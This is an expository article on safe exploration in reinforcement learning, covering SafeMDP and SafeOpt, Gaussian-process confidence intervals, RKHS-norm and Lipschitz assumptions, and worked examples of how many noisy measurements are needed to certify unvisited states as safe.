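# Cautious exploration: statistical confidence in the safety of unvisited states and actions from noisy measurements

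## The problem: learning what is safe without trying what is unsafe

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown environment without causing harm in the process. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by acting and observing the results. Most do this by trial and error, so they avoid a harmful action only after trying it. This is acceptable in a game or simulator, but not where a single mistake could wreck a machine or injure a patient. A more cautious agent takes noisy measurements where it already knows it is safe and uses them to infer, at a stated level of confidence, which untried states and actions nearby are also safe.

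*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) illustrates the problem with a Mars rover that can climb slopes of at most 30 degrees and can travel 20 metres before an operator on Earth can send new instructions. Suppose the rover can measure the ground only where it stands. The next square metre may be level or the foot of a bank too steep to climb, and the rover cannot know for certain which it is before moving. But if the ground changes gradually enough, the heights it has already measured are evidence about the heights ahead. Much of the theory is about defining exactly how gradual the change must be.

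### The terms of the problem

Turchetta and colleagues describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a transition rule that governs the next state, and a function that assigns a number to what the agent does. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Transitions in an MDP are generally random, but in their version they are deterministic and known to the agent, so action a in state s always leads to state f(s, a). For the rover, the states are one-metre squares on a map, the actions are up, down, left and right, and f gives the neighbouring square. A state-action pair is one state together with one action, such as being on a particular square and driving up.

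Here r(s, a) measures the safety of taking action a in state s, rather than the reward it usually represents in an MDP. The agent does not know this function at the start, yet every state-action pair it visits must have a value at or above a threshold h. For the rover, r is the height of the present square minus the height of the next one, so a climb gives a negative number. Turchetta and colleagues limit climbs to 25 degrees, some way below what the rover can manage, which makes h about −0.47 metres over a distance of one metre. A step up of 40 centimetres is therefore allowed, but one of 60 centimetres is not. The threshold also allows any descent, even into a crater that the rover can never climb out of, so it is not enough on its own to keep the rover safe.

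To keep the notation simple, they mostly write safety as a function of the state alone, r(s), and handle the general case by treating each action as an extra state that the agent passes through. The formulas below use the same convention.

A measurement at s returns y = r(s) + ω, where ω is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Repeating the measurement reduces the uncertainty about r(s) but never removes it. The agent must be at s to measure r(s), but it need not measure at every state it visits, and it typically moves many more times than it measures. The agent starts with a seed set S₀ of states it knows to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues also require that the agent can travel between any two states of S₀ without leaving S₀. A single state with an action that leads back to itself meets this requirement. The certified safe set is everything the agent can currently classify as safe.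 It begins as S₀ and grows from there.

### Safe at every step

Much research on safe reinforcement learning sets a weaker requirement than avoiding every unsafe action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to formulate a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected cumulative cost, which is the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that crashes once in a hundred episodes satisfies the constraint. An instantaneous constraint applies to each time step separately, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives two examples: a maximum torque on a robot's joints, and a maximum dose of a drug, since a low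 average dose does not help a patient who has had an overdose.

It also matters when the constraint begins to apply. An engineer with a faithful simulator can let a virtual agent crash any number of times and require only that the final policy be safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) reserves the term safe exploration for cases where every intermediate policy must be safe too, because the agent is learning in the real environment. Wachi and colleagues place SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, and its predecessor SafeOpt in this stricter category.

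Wachi and colleagues write the strict constraint as one that holds with probability one. Noisy measurements cannot provide that certainty, so the SafeMDP theorem instead guarantees that every state along the whole path is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the user will accept. It matters that δ covers the whole run, because an agent with an independent 1% chance of failure at each step would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 500 steps.

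### Why a seed set and regularity are necessary

Without a seed set, the agent has no first move it knows to be safe, so even its first measurement would be a risk. Turchetta and colleagues call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe.

Inferring the safety of unvisited states requires regularity, some limit on how abruptly the safety function can change. If the values at neighbouring states are unrelated, even a thousand perfect measurements at one state reveal nothing about the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss,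 and the agent can only guess which is which.

Yang and colleagues formalise this intuition in a setting where the transition rule, rather than the safety function, is unknown. Their agent has a model that lists, for each state-action pair, all the next states that might follow. It may use a zone of pairs only if every listed outcome satisfies the constraint and leaves it with another pair in the zone to use. They prove that the largest such zone can grow only if the agent rules out a listed outcome for some pair outside it. All the agent's data come from inside the zone, so any method needs some rule for generalising from those data to pairs outside. Yang and colleagues conclude that this requires some form of continuity. They prove that the model must be revised outside the zone, but their step from there to continuity is informal, and it holds only if "continuity" is understood broadly.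 *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), for instance, takes what an agent has learned about the dynamics of safe state-action pairs and extends it to analogous pairs whose safety is still in doubt.

A safe starting point and a smooth function are not enough if the agent faces situations too far from that starting point. Liaw and Plaut prove this for an agent that faces a new input in each of T rounds and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be hugely negative. The agent knows that committing is good at one reference input, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every input lies at distance T from the reference, the reward could be 1 everywhere, or it could fall steadily with distance to 1 − LT at those inputs. The agent may lose LT − 1 in a single round if it ever commits, and may forgo a reward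 of 1 in all T rounds if it never does, so its potential loss grows in proportion to T either way. Similarly, a rover cannot establish through any sequence of cautious steps that a plateau beyond a wide ravine is safe, even if it is.

Instead of a seed set, Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor, such as a human supervisor, whom it can ask what to do. The agent must still decide when to ask, so they also make a regularity assumption, namely that the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one.

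### Two ways to state regularity

The simpler one is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|r(s) − r(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

for all states s and s′, where d is the distance between them. Picture a cone with its tip at a measured value and its sides sloping down at rate L. The function can never dip below the cone. If the safety function stands 3 units above the threshold at some point and L is 2 units per metre, everything within 1.5 metres is safe. If noise leaves the measured value uncertain by 1 unit either way, and the reading is 3 units above the threshold, the agent can count on only 2 of them, and the radius shrinks to 1 metre.

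The other statement uses a kernel, a function k(s, s′) that sets how strongly the values at two points are assumed to be related. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) informally describes it as a measure of similarity. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖s − s′‖²/ℓ²), which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ. Matérn kernels also have a parameter for smoothness. For the Martian terrain, Turchetta and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2 and a length scale of 14.5 metres. This implies that the correlation between two heights is about 0.996 at one metre apart, 0.52 at 14.5 metres and 0.01 at 50 metres, so the rover can infer a good deal from a measurement about the next square but almost nothing about terrain 50 metres away.

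Fixing the second argument of a kernel at a point sᵢ gives a smooth bump centred at sᵢ. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel consists of all weighted sums of such bumps, with positive or negative weights wᵢ, together with the limits of these sums. For a finite sum, the squared RKHS norm is the sum of wᵢwⱼk(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all i and j. The norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Building a steep drop out of broad bumps requires large positive weights next to large negative ones, which makes the norm large. For example, if two points have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but one that equals 1 at the first and 0 at the second has a norm of at least 2.29. An agent that knows the norm is at most B = 2 can therefore rule out such a drop.

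*Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) proves that a function's RKHS norm is a Lipschitz constant for that function when distance is measured with the kernel. SafeOpt and SafeMDP nevertheless assume both a bounded RKHS norm and a Lipschitz constant for ordinary distance. The agent uses the kernel to combine many noisy measurements into one estimate, then uses the Lipschitz constant to extend a bound at one state to nearby states.

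Neither number comes from the data, so an engineer has to supply both. On a finite set of options, with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm, so the difficulty is knowing a bound on it. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, regard such a bound as very hard to derive from reasonable prior knowledge, and propose algorithms whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) counters that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate. Unlike the norm, though, the Lipschitz constant has an everyday physical meaning that a specialist can debate, namely the fastest possible change per metre or per unit of dose.

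### From measurements to predictions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite collection of points, the function values follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel supplies their covariances. Before any measurement the process expresses only the assumed smoothness: the prediction is 0 everywhere (a convention that costs nothing, since one can subtract any other starting guess) and the variance at s is k(s, s). After t measurements, at states s₁ to sₜ, the prediction and its variance at any state s, visited or not, are

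μₜ(s) = kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₜ(s)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(s)

Here yₜ is the column of the t measured values, and kₜ(s) is the column of kernel values between s and each measured state. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row. Kₜ is the t-by-t matrix of kernel values among the measured states, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The variance of the measurement noise is σ², while σₜ²(s) is the variance of the prediction. The posterior mean μₜ(s) is a weighted sum of the measurements. Measurements at states similar to s get more weight, and the inverse matrix discounts them for noise and redundancy.

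For example, let k(s, s) = 1 and σ² = 0.1, and suppose the agent measures y at s₁. The prediction at s₁ is then 0.91y, with a standard deviation of 0.30. At a close neighbour, with a kernel value of 0.9, it is 0.82y with a standard deviation of 0.51. At a distant state, with a kernel value of 0.1, it is 0.09y with a standard deviation of 0.995, barely below the starting value of 1. Repeated measurements at s₁ drive the uncertainty there towards zero, but the standard deviation at the close neighbour never falls below about 0.44. This remaining uncertainty comes from the distance between the two states, not from noise, so the agent has to move outward to reduce it.

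For a fixed kernel and noise level, the variance σₜ²(s) depends only on where the agent has measured and how often, because the measured values yₜ do not appear in its formula. A wrongly chosen kernel can therefore produce a small standard deviation around a wrong prediction, and the agent cannot detect this error from σₜ²(s).

To classify a state, the agent subtracts β standard deviations from the prediction and checks whether the result is still at least h. Choosing β is difficult, partly because the Gaussian process treats the safety function as random, while the actual terrain is fixed but unknown to the agent. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the guarantee must hold for this one fixed function, at all states and times together, with only the data treated as random, and the posterior variance alone does not provide that.

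### From 2012 to 2016

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and so recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift. They defined a policy as safe if an operator could call the agent back at a random moment and it would reach home with at least a chosen probability. Deciding whether such policies exist is NP-hard in general, so they substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They also saw that the agent must be able to "learn about state-action pairs before visiting them", and that this requires beliefs in which different states are correlated. According to *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*,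 they obtained that correlation from a function, known to the agent in advance, that computes the dynamics from observable attributes of a state.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which leaves out movement between states. The agent chooses from a finite set of options, such as patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, and can try any option at any time. It looks for the option with the highest value while never choosing one whose value is below the threshold h. Starting from a seed set, it uses a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to certify further options as safe, tries some of those, and certifies more. Sui and colleagues wrote that Moldovan and Abbeel's problem is more general, but that safe policies do not always exist for it, the algorithms are far more complex,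 and convergence is not guaranteed.

SafeMDP joined the two lines of work in 2016. It kept SafeOpt's growing safe set, but its agent must travel to a state to measure it. The rover may enter a new state only if the state is certified, the rover can reach it, and the rover can then return to the certified safe set through safe states alone. This last condition, called returnability, is a version of Moldovan and Abbeel's idea that takes less computation, since their method solves a large linear program at every time step.

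Moldovan and Abbeel had warned against defining safety through sets of safe states, because with random transitions an action that is tolerable once may be ruinous when repeated. SafeMDP can define safety through such sets because it assumes that transitions are deterministic and known to the agent, which leaves the safety function as the only unknown.

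## Proofs about confidence: what noisy measurements can establish

A proof of safety needs a confidence multiplier β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval the agent ever relies on (the prediction plus or minus β standard deviations) contains the true value of the safety function. The required β depends on the noise, how the agent chooses where to measure, and what one assumes about the safety function. An example with two states is enough to show the main effects.

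### One measured state and its neighbour

Suppose an agent can measure at a state s₁ but has never visited the neighbouring state s₂. Before any measurement, the Gaussian process gives the value at each state a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two values. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 (variance 0.25), the threshold is 0, and β is 2. The agent takes n readings at s₁ that average 1.5.

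Those n readings carry the same information as a single reading with noise variance 0.25/n, so the general formulas for the posterior reduce to

prediction at s₂ = 0.9 × 1.5 × n/(n + 0.25)

variance at s₂ = 1 − 0.81 × n/(n + 0.25)

With one reading, n/(n + 0.25) is 0.8. The reading of 1.5 becomes an estimate of 1.2 at s₁, because the process pulls a noisy reading towards its starting guess of 0. The correlation of 0.9 turns this into a prediction of 1.08 at s₂. The variance there is 1 − 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.352, which makes the standard deviation 0.593 and the lower bound 1.08 − 2 × 0.593 = −0.11. The agent may not enter s₂ yet. If it keeps measuring at s₁ and the average stays at 1.5, the lower bound at s₂ rises:

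| Readings at s₁ | Prediction at s₂ | Standard deviation at s₂ | Lower bound at s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.593 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.529 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.487 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.33 | 0.450 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.438 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.35 | 0.436 | 0.48 |

Two readings certify s₂, but further readings soon add very little. Writing the variance another way shows why:

variance at s₂ = 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.25/(n + 0.25)

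The second term is the agent's remaining uncertainty about s₁, carried over to s₂. It shrinks with repeated readings, from 0.162 after one to 0.048 after four and 0.002 after a hundred. The 0.19 is due to the distance between the states and does not shrink. It equals 1 − 0.9², the share of the variation at s₂ that is unrelated to the value at s₁.

This floor reflects real uncertainty about the value at s₂. Even if the agent knew that r(s₁) was exactly 1.5, and knew only that the RKHS norm was at most B, the value at s₂ could lie anywhere within 0.436 × √(B² − 1.5²) of 1.35. For B = 2.5 the square root is exactly 2, so a permissible function can equal 1.5 at s₁ and 0.48 at s₂. States less correlated with s₁ are harder to certify. With a multiplier of 2 and an average reading of 1.5, no number of readings at s₁ can certify a state whose correlation with s₁ is below 0.8.

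How much a measurement at another state shrinks the distance part depends on where that state is. Suppose the kernel is squared-exponential and a second certified state lies behind s₁, on the same line and at the same spacing. Knowing both values exactly cuts the standard deviation at s₂ from 0.44 to 0.26, because two values give some information about the slope. If the second state were instead on the far side of s₂, the standard deviation would fall to 0.15, but the agent usually has not reached that side.

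The proof for SafeMDP bounds the safety of s₂ slightly differently. It takes the lower bound at s₁, which is 0.93 after four readings, and subtracts the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two states. In their experiments, however, Turchetta and colleagues classified each state by its own interval, as in the table. The reliability of both methods depends on β.

### One interval, or all of them at once

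Statisticians often use a multiplier of 2 because a normally distributed quantity falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. The 95% figure applies to one state at one moment, both chosen in advance. An exploring agent computes an interval for every state after every measurement, and it enters the states whose intervals look favourable. If even one lower bound exceeds the true value when the agent relies on it, the agent may enter an unsafe state.

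Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, show how to cover all the intervals together when the safety function really is a random draw from the Gaussian process. (Their own subject was finding the maximum of an unknown function, with no safety constraint.) Given the data, the value at any one state is then normal, and it lies more than β standard deviations from its prediction with probability at most exp(−β²/2). The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. So one divides δ among all the states and all the time steps, giving later steps ever smaller shares so that the infinite sum stays at δ. For a finite number N of states this leads to

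β = √(2 ln(N π² t² / (6δ)))

With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, β is 4.6 at the first step and 6.8 at the five-hundredth. Covering every state at every step therefore makes β two or three times the textbook value. The increase isn't much larger because β depends on the number of states and steps only through a logarithm.

A per-step guarantee avoids that drawback but is much weaker. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues fixed their parameter at 2, which corresponds to a multiplier of √2, or about 1.41. They explained that proven multi-step safety makes the agent conservative, so they aimed for "safety per iteration rather than jointly over all the iterations". Under the process's assumptions, a state whose lower bound equals the threshold then has a 7.9% chance of being unsafe. If an agent entered ten such states and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe visit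 would be 56%. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated, so the actual chance would be lower, but it still rises as the agent enters new states. Fiedler and colleagues have since shown in simulations that fixed multipliers of this kind can fail to provide the stated confidence.

Even an agent that stays at one state and measures it forever will eventually be misled. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about running averages, the error of the average will at some point exceed any fixed number of its standard deviations, with probability one. On this scale, the largest errors grow extremely slowly, roughly as √(2 ln ln n), which is only about 2.3 after a million readings. For runs of realistic length, the number of different states matters far more than the number of repetitions.

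Another reason SafeMDP requires all intervals to hold at once is that, at each step, it keeps only the overlap between a state's new interval and all its earlier ones. The set of states above the threshold therefore never shrinks, but an erroneous lower bound remains even after later readings contradict it.

### A fixed function instead of a random one

The argument of Srinivas and colleagues above holds only if the safety function is drawn from the assumed Gaussian process. In proofs for a fixed function, only the noise is random, and the function's RKHS norm is assumed to be at most B.

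Assuming that a function is drawn from a Gaussian process does not imply that its RKHS norm is at most B, or the reverse. Srinivas and colleagues point out that on a continuous domain a random draw from the process has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because random draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. On a finite set of N states the norm is finite, but its square averages N over random draws, so a typical draw on 1,000 states has a norm of about 32. An engineer who picks B = 2 has therefore assumed a far smoother function than a typical draw from the Gaussian process.

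For a fixed function, the prediction error at a state has two sources, which *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) bounds separately. The first would remain even without noise, because the prediction shrinks towards 0 and has to estimate the function between measured states. This error is at most B posterior standard deviations. The second is the noise in the readings, weighted as the prediction weights the readings. β is therefore B plus a term for the noise, and the noise term is harder to bound.

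B has to be right from the start. Srinivas and colleagues note that an optimiser without a known bound can begin with a guess and double it as needed. That works when a wrong guess only wastes measurements, but an agent whose first guess is too low may enter an unsafe state before it has any reason to double it.

### Why choosing points from noisy data widens the interval

If an experimenter fixes all the measurement locations in advance, the noise part is easy to bound. The weights in the prediction depend only on the locations, so the noise at any given state is a fixed weighted sum of independent errors. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, give the resulting multiplier for a single state as

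β = B + (R/σ) √(2 ln(2/δ))

where R measures the size of the noise and σ² is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process. When R equals σ and δ is 0.05, this is B + 2.7, however many readings there are.

A safe explorer cannot plan like this, because its early readings, including their noise, determine where it may go next. The weights and the errors are therefore no longer independent. Suppose an agent measures a state whose true value is 0, moves on if the first reading is positive, and takes a second reading if it is negative. Each reading is unbiased, but the agent's final average is too high by 0.2 noise standard deviations in expectation, because only negative first readings are averaged with a second one.

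If the function is drawn at random from the Gaussian process, the posterior given the readings is the same however the agent chose the locations. But if the function is fixed, a proof has to hold for every rule the agent might use to choose its next location. The standard tool for this is self-normalised concentration, which *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes informally as controlling random processes after rescaling them by their own variance.

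Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof of such a bound works like a betting game. Take the noise to have R = 1 and pick any function g. Before each reading, a gambler stakes g at the chosen location on the noise about to occur. After t readings the gambler's fortune is

exp( Σ g(sᵢ)ωᵢ − ½ Σ g(sᵢ)² )

where ωᵢ is the noise in the i-th reading and the sums run over all t readings. The fortune starts at 1 and cannot grow on average in any round, whatever rule picked the location, because the location is settled before the noise arrives. Averaging the fortunes of many gamblers, with each g drawn from a Gaussian process, gives another game with the same property. This average can be computed exactly. It becomes very large whenever the noise lines up with any pattern that the kernel regards as plausible. But a gambler who starts with 1 in a game with no expected gain has at most a δ chance of ever holding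 1/δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise never lines up too closely with a plausible function at any time.

The bound holds for every time step and every state at once, so δ does not have to be divided among them. In exchange, a term that depends on the determinant of the kernel matrix makes the bound wider. This term roughly counts how many patterns the readings could distinguish, since noise could be mistaken for any of them.

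Two of the three formulas below rely on bounds of this kind. SafeMDP's formula is older and does not. Chowdhury and Gopalan credit their improvement on it to their new bound.

### Three formulas for the multiplier

The information gain γ is the most that t readings could reveal about the safety function, maximised over all the places where the agent might take them. In the notation of Srinivas and colleagues,

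γₜ = max ½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

where K is the kernel matrix of the t chosen locations. SafeMDP takes its multiplier from their work:

β = √(2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ))

Both papers print 2B rather than 2B² because they use B to bound the squared norm. The proof requires noise that has mean zero given everything that has happened so far and never exceeds σ in size. Turchetta and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in their problem statement, but such noise exceeds σ in size about a third of the time, so their lemma does not cover it.

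Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this with

β = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The theorem requires only that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as they would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Gaussian noise qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R. The theorem holds for a posterior computed with an assumed noise variance slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is, so one cannot use this β directly with a standard deviation computed with σ² = 0.25.

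The third formula uses the determinant itself:

β = B + (R/σ) √(ln det(I + Kₜ/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Fiedler and colleagues obtained this bound by combining two results from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*. They found that machine-learning researchers had rarely used it and that others had recently rediscovered it. The bound again requires sub-Gaussian noise. Kₜ is the kernel matrix of the places where the agent has measured, so a computer can evaluate the formula directly. Chowdhury and Gopalan's γ, by contrast, is a worst case over the whole domain, including regions the agent may never be allowed to enter. If the agent stays in a small certified region, the determinant is small, and the bound reflects only the measurements the agent has made.

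These papers define γ differently, so its values are not directly comparable between them. Srinivas and colleagues include the factor ½ and divide the kernel matrix by the noise variance. Chowdhury and Gopalan do the same but with an assumed variance near 1. Vakili and colleagues drop the ½ and do not divide by the noise variance, writing ln det(σ²I + K). For a single reading in the two-state example, these definitions give 0.80, 0.35 and 0.22. A fourth definition, ln det(I + K/σ²), gives 1.61.

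The multipliers differ far more in size. For B = 1, γ = 1, t = 1 and δ = 0.05, the SafeMDP formula gives √(2 + 300 × 26.9), which is about 90. Nearly all of it comes from the constant 300 and the cubed logarithm. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to show how fast an optimiser's losses grow with time. Constants do not matter for that, and they said they had not optimised theirs.

In the two-state example, a multiplier of 90 puts the lower bound at s₂ at about −52 after one reading and −38 after infinitely many. These numbers are absurd on their face. With a prior variance of 1, a function with norm at most 1 can never leave the range from −1 to 1, so the agent knew more before it took any measurement than the interval tells it afterwards. (For the same reason a true value of 1.5 at s₁ requires B to be at least 1.5. Raising B to 1.5 changes the multiplier only in the second decimal place.)

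To compare the three formulas on equal terms, suppose B = 1.5 and the noise is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. This noise satisfies all three noise assumptions with σ = R = 0.5.

| Formula | Noise assumption | Lower bound at s₂ after one reading of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, with γ = 1 and t = 1 | Never larger than σ | −52 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan's, with γ = 1 and assumed variance 1 | R-sub-Gaussian | −1.7 |
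| Determinant form | R-sub-Gaussian | −1.4 |

The two formulas differ even more in how many readings they need. With the determinant form, three readings averaging 1.5 lift the lower bound at s₁ itself above 0. The SafeMDP formula needs more than a million, because its multiplier keeps growing as the agent takes more readings.

Yet even the determinant form cannot certify s₂ from s₁ alone. The lower bound at s₂ can be positive only if β is below 1.35/0.436, or 3.10, and with B = 1.5 the determinant form gives a β of at least 3.9. The agent has to take a shorter step. After a hundred readings averaging 1.5, it can certify states whose correlation with s₁ is at least 0.96. Under the squared-exponential kernel exp(−d²/ℓ²), these states are within 0.21 length scales of s₁, while s₂ is 0.32 length scales away. With a multiplier of 90, the agent can certify only states within about 0.01 length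 scales, even if it knows r(s₁) exactly. Proofs that hold for a fixed function are thus usable in principle, but only if the agent can move in small steps or knows a small B.

How fast β grows over a long run depends on the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues proved that in d dimensions γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d + 1) for the squared-exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels it can grow as a power of t. For the rover's kernel (smoothness 5/2 in two dimensions), the best current bound gives a power of 2/7, up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, ten times as many readings would raise the noise part of β by about 40%, since β contains √γ.

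### Can a better proof remove the information gain?

The multiplier for locations fixed in advance contains no γ, while the multipliers for adaptively chosen locations contain √γ. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues asked whether this difference is unavoidable or only a weakness of the proofs. They expected a sharper proof to replace √γ with a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of readings. This would have let a safe explorer use narrower intervals and take larger steps at no extra risk.

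*Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) proves that no such argument can work for all kernels. It constructs a kernel and a rule for choosing locations for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error reaches the order of B + (R/σ)√γ posterior standard deviations. Together with the existing upper bound, this shows that the smallest valid multiplier for that kernel is B + (R/σ)√(γ + ln(1/δ)), up to constant factors.

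Each location in their construction has two coordinates, a number a between −1 and 1 and an angle b. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, so the model fits each reading as a slope times a plus a smooth wave in b. The true function is −Ba, with no wave. The rule visits a grid of equally spaced angles in the same order twenty times, on a schedule fixed in advance, and chooses only a adaptively. The rule is designed using the true function, so it can subtract the true value from every past reading and recover the noise exactly. It then sets the next a to a small weighted sum of the past noise, with the sign reversed.

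As a result, the noise and a become statistically dependent. The regression has to split each reading between slope and wave, and the rule makes noise, which belongs to neither, look like slope. Each a is small, so the readings provide little information about the slope, and the posterior standard deviation at the test location, (1, 0), stays between about 0.3 and 1.7. Meanwhile, the small distortions from many different wave patterns add up, so the prediction at that location gets worse as data accumulate, while the reported uncertainty barely changes.

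Any guarantee that holds for every kernel and every sampling rule must cover this case, so it must include √γ. The implication for a particular safe explorer is less clear, because the rule in the construction needs to know the true function, which no explorer does. SafeMDP picks the candidate state with the widest interval. The posterior standard deviations behind those widths depend only on where it has measured, and the readings affect its choice mainly by determining which states are candidates. A proof tailored to such a rule might still give a tighter bound.

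If we ignore the part due to B and set R = σ, the error that Hu and Simchi-Levi guarantee reaches two standard deviations only when γ is in the tens of thousands. Their result is about long-run growth, and is not evidence that intervals fail in a run of a few hundred measurements. They also leave open whether √γ is necessary for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone, and safe explorers mostly use these kernels. Their lower bound applies to intervals centred on the posterior mean with a width proportional to the posterior standard deviation, and might not hold for other kinds of interval.

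One known way around the problem is to work in batches. The agent picks a set of locations before it sees any of their readings, applies the fixed-location multiplier to that batch alone, and then starts afresh. Vakili and colleagues cite work on optimisation that does this. A safe explorer could in principle do the same inside its certified set, but it would have to discard its earlier readings each time. In short runs it might gain nothing. Covering 1,000 states with the fixed-location formula means dividing δ by 1,000, which raises the noise part from 2.7 to 4.6 when R = σ. In the example, the determinant form covers all states with a noise part of 2.8 after one reading and 3.5 after a hundred readings at the same state.

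### How many measurements a safety margin requires

A sharper multiplier cannot change how much information a noisy reading contains. Suppose the agent can measure a state directly, with Gaussian noise, and the true value lies a margin m above the threshold. The agent wants to certify the state with probability at least 1 − δ, but to certify it with probability at most δ if the value is really just below the threshold. A standard argument from statistics shows that it needs on average at least

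(2σ²/m²) ln(1/(2.4δ))

readings. For σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 that is about 106 readings for a margin of 0.1, and 10,600 for a margin of 0.01. Halving the margin quadruples the work, and a state exactly at the threshold is out of reach for good. This is why SafeMDP stops at a chosen accuracy ε, which also enters its bound on the total number of measurements.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, proved a related lower bound for an agent that must also find the best option. Their example is a trial of several drugs. Drug i at dose a has effect aθᵢ and toxicity aμᵢ, and toxicity must not exceed a known limit c. Each measurement gives a noisy reading of both. The experimenter wants to know which drug has the greatest effect at its highest safe dose, which is c/μᵢ. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which drug i falls short of the best drug in this respect,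 and mark the best drug's values with a star. For noise of variance 1, the expected number of measurements is at least

(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ\*²/μ\*² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²) / Δᵢ²

where the sum runs over all the drugs except the best. The inverse square appears again, though Δᵢ is a gap between two drugs and not a distance to the safety limit. The 1 in the numerator is the ordinary cost of telling two effects apart. The other two terms are the cost of finding out where the safe doses end.

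In an example with two drugs and c = 1, the first drug has θ = 1 and μ = 1, and the second has θ = 0.9 and μ = 1.5. The greatest safe effects are 1 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 21 measurements, compared with 9 from the first term alone, so not knowing the safety limits more than doubles the minimum. Wang and colleagues proved this bound for an agent that may use every safe dose from the outset, without first establishing that it is safe, so the bound also applies to a cautious agent.

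The upper bound on the number of measurements their algorithm needs depends on the distance to the limit itself. If the largest available dose M of a drug is safe, the algorithm has to confirm this, which adds a term proportional to 1/(c − Mμ)² to the bound, where c − Mμ is the remaining safety margin at that dose.

These counts apply only if the agent can measure the option or get as close to it as it likes. The requirement is stricter for an unvisited state, because repeated readings elsewhere don't shrink the part of the uncertainty that comes from distance. In the two-state example with β = 2, two readings at s₁ are enough to certify s₂ if they average 1.5. If the average is 1.0, it takes 25 readings, and at 0.97 it takes about 560. At 0.96 no number of readings is enough, even though s₁ is clearly safe and the best guess for s₂ is 0.86 above the threshold.

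## Proofs about expansion: how the safe set grows

A measurement at one state lets the agent certify only nearby states, so the agent has to move to newly certified states and measure there to learn about states further away. SafeMDP does this in rounds, each ending with one measurement that may let the agent certify new states in the next round.

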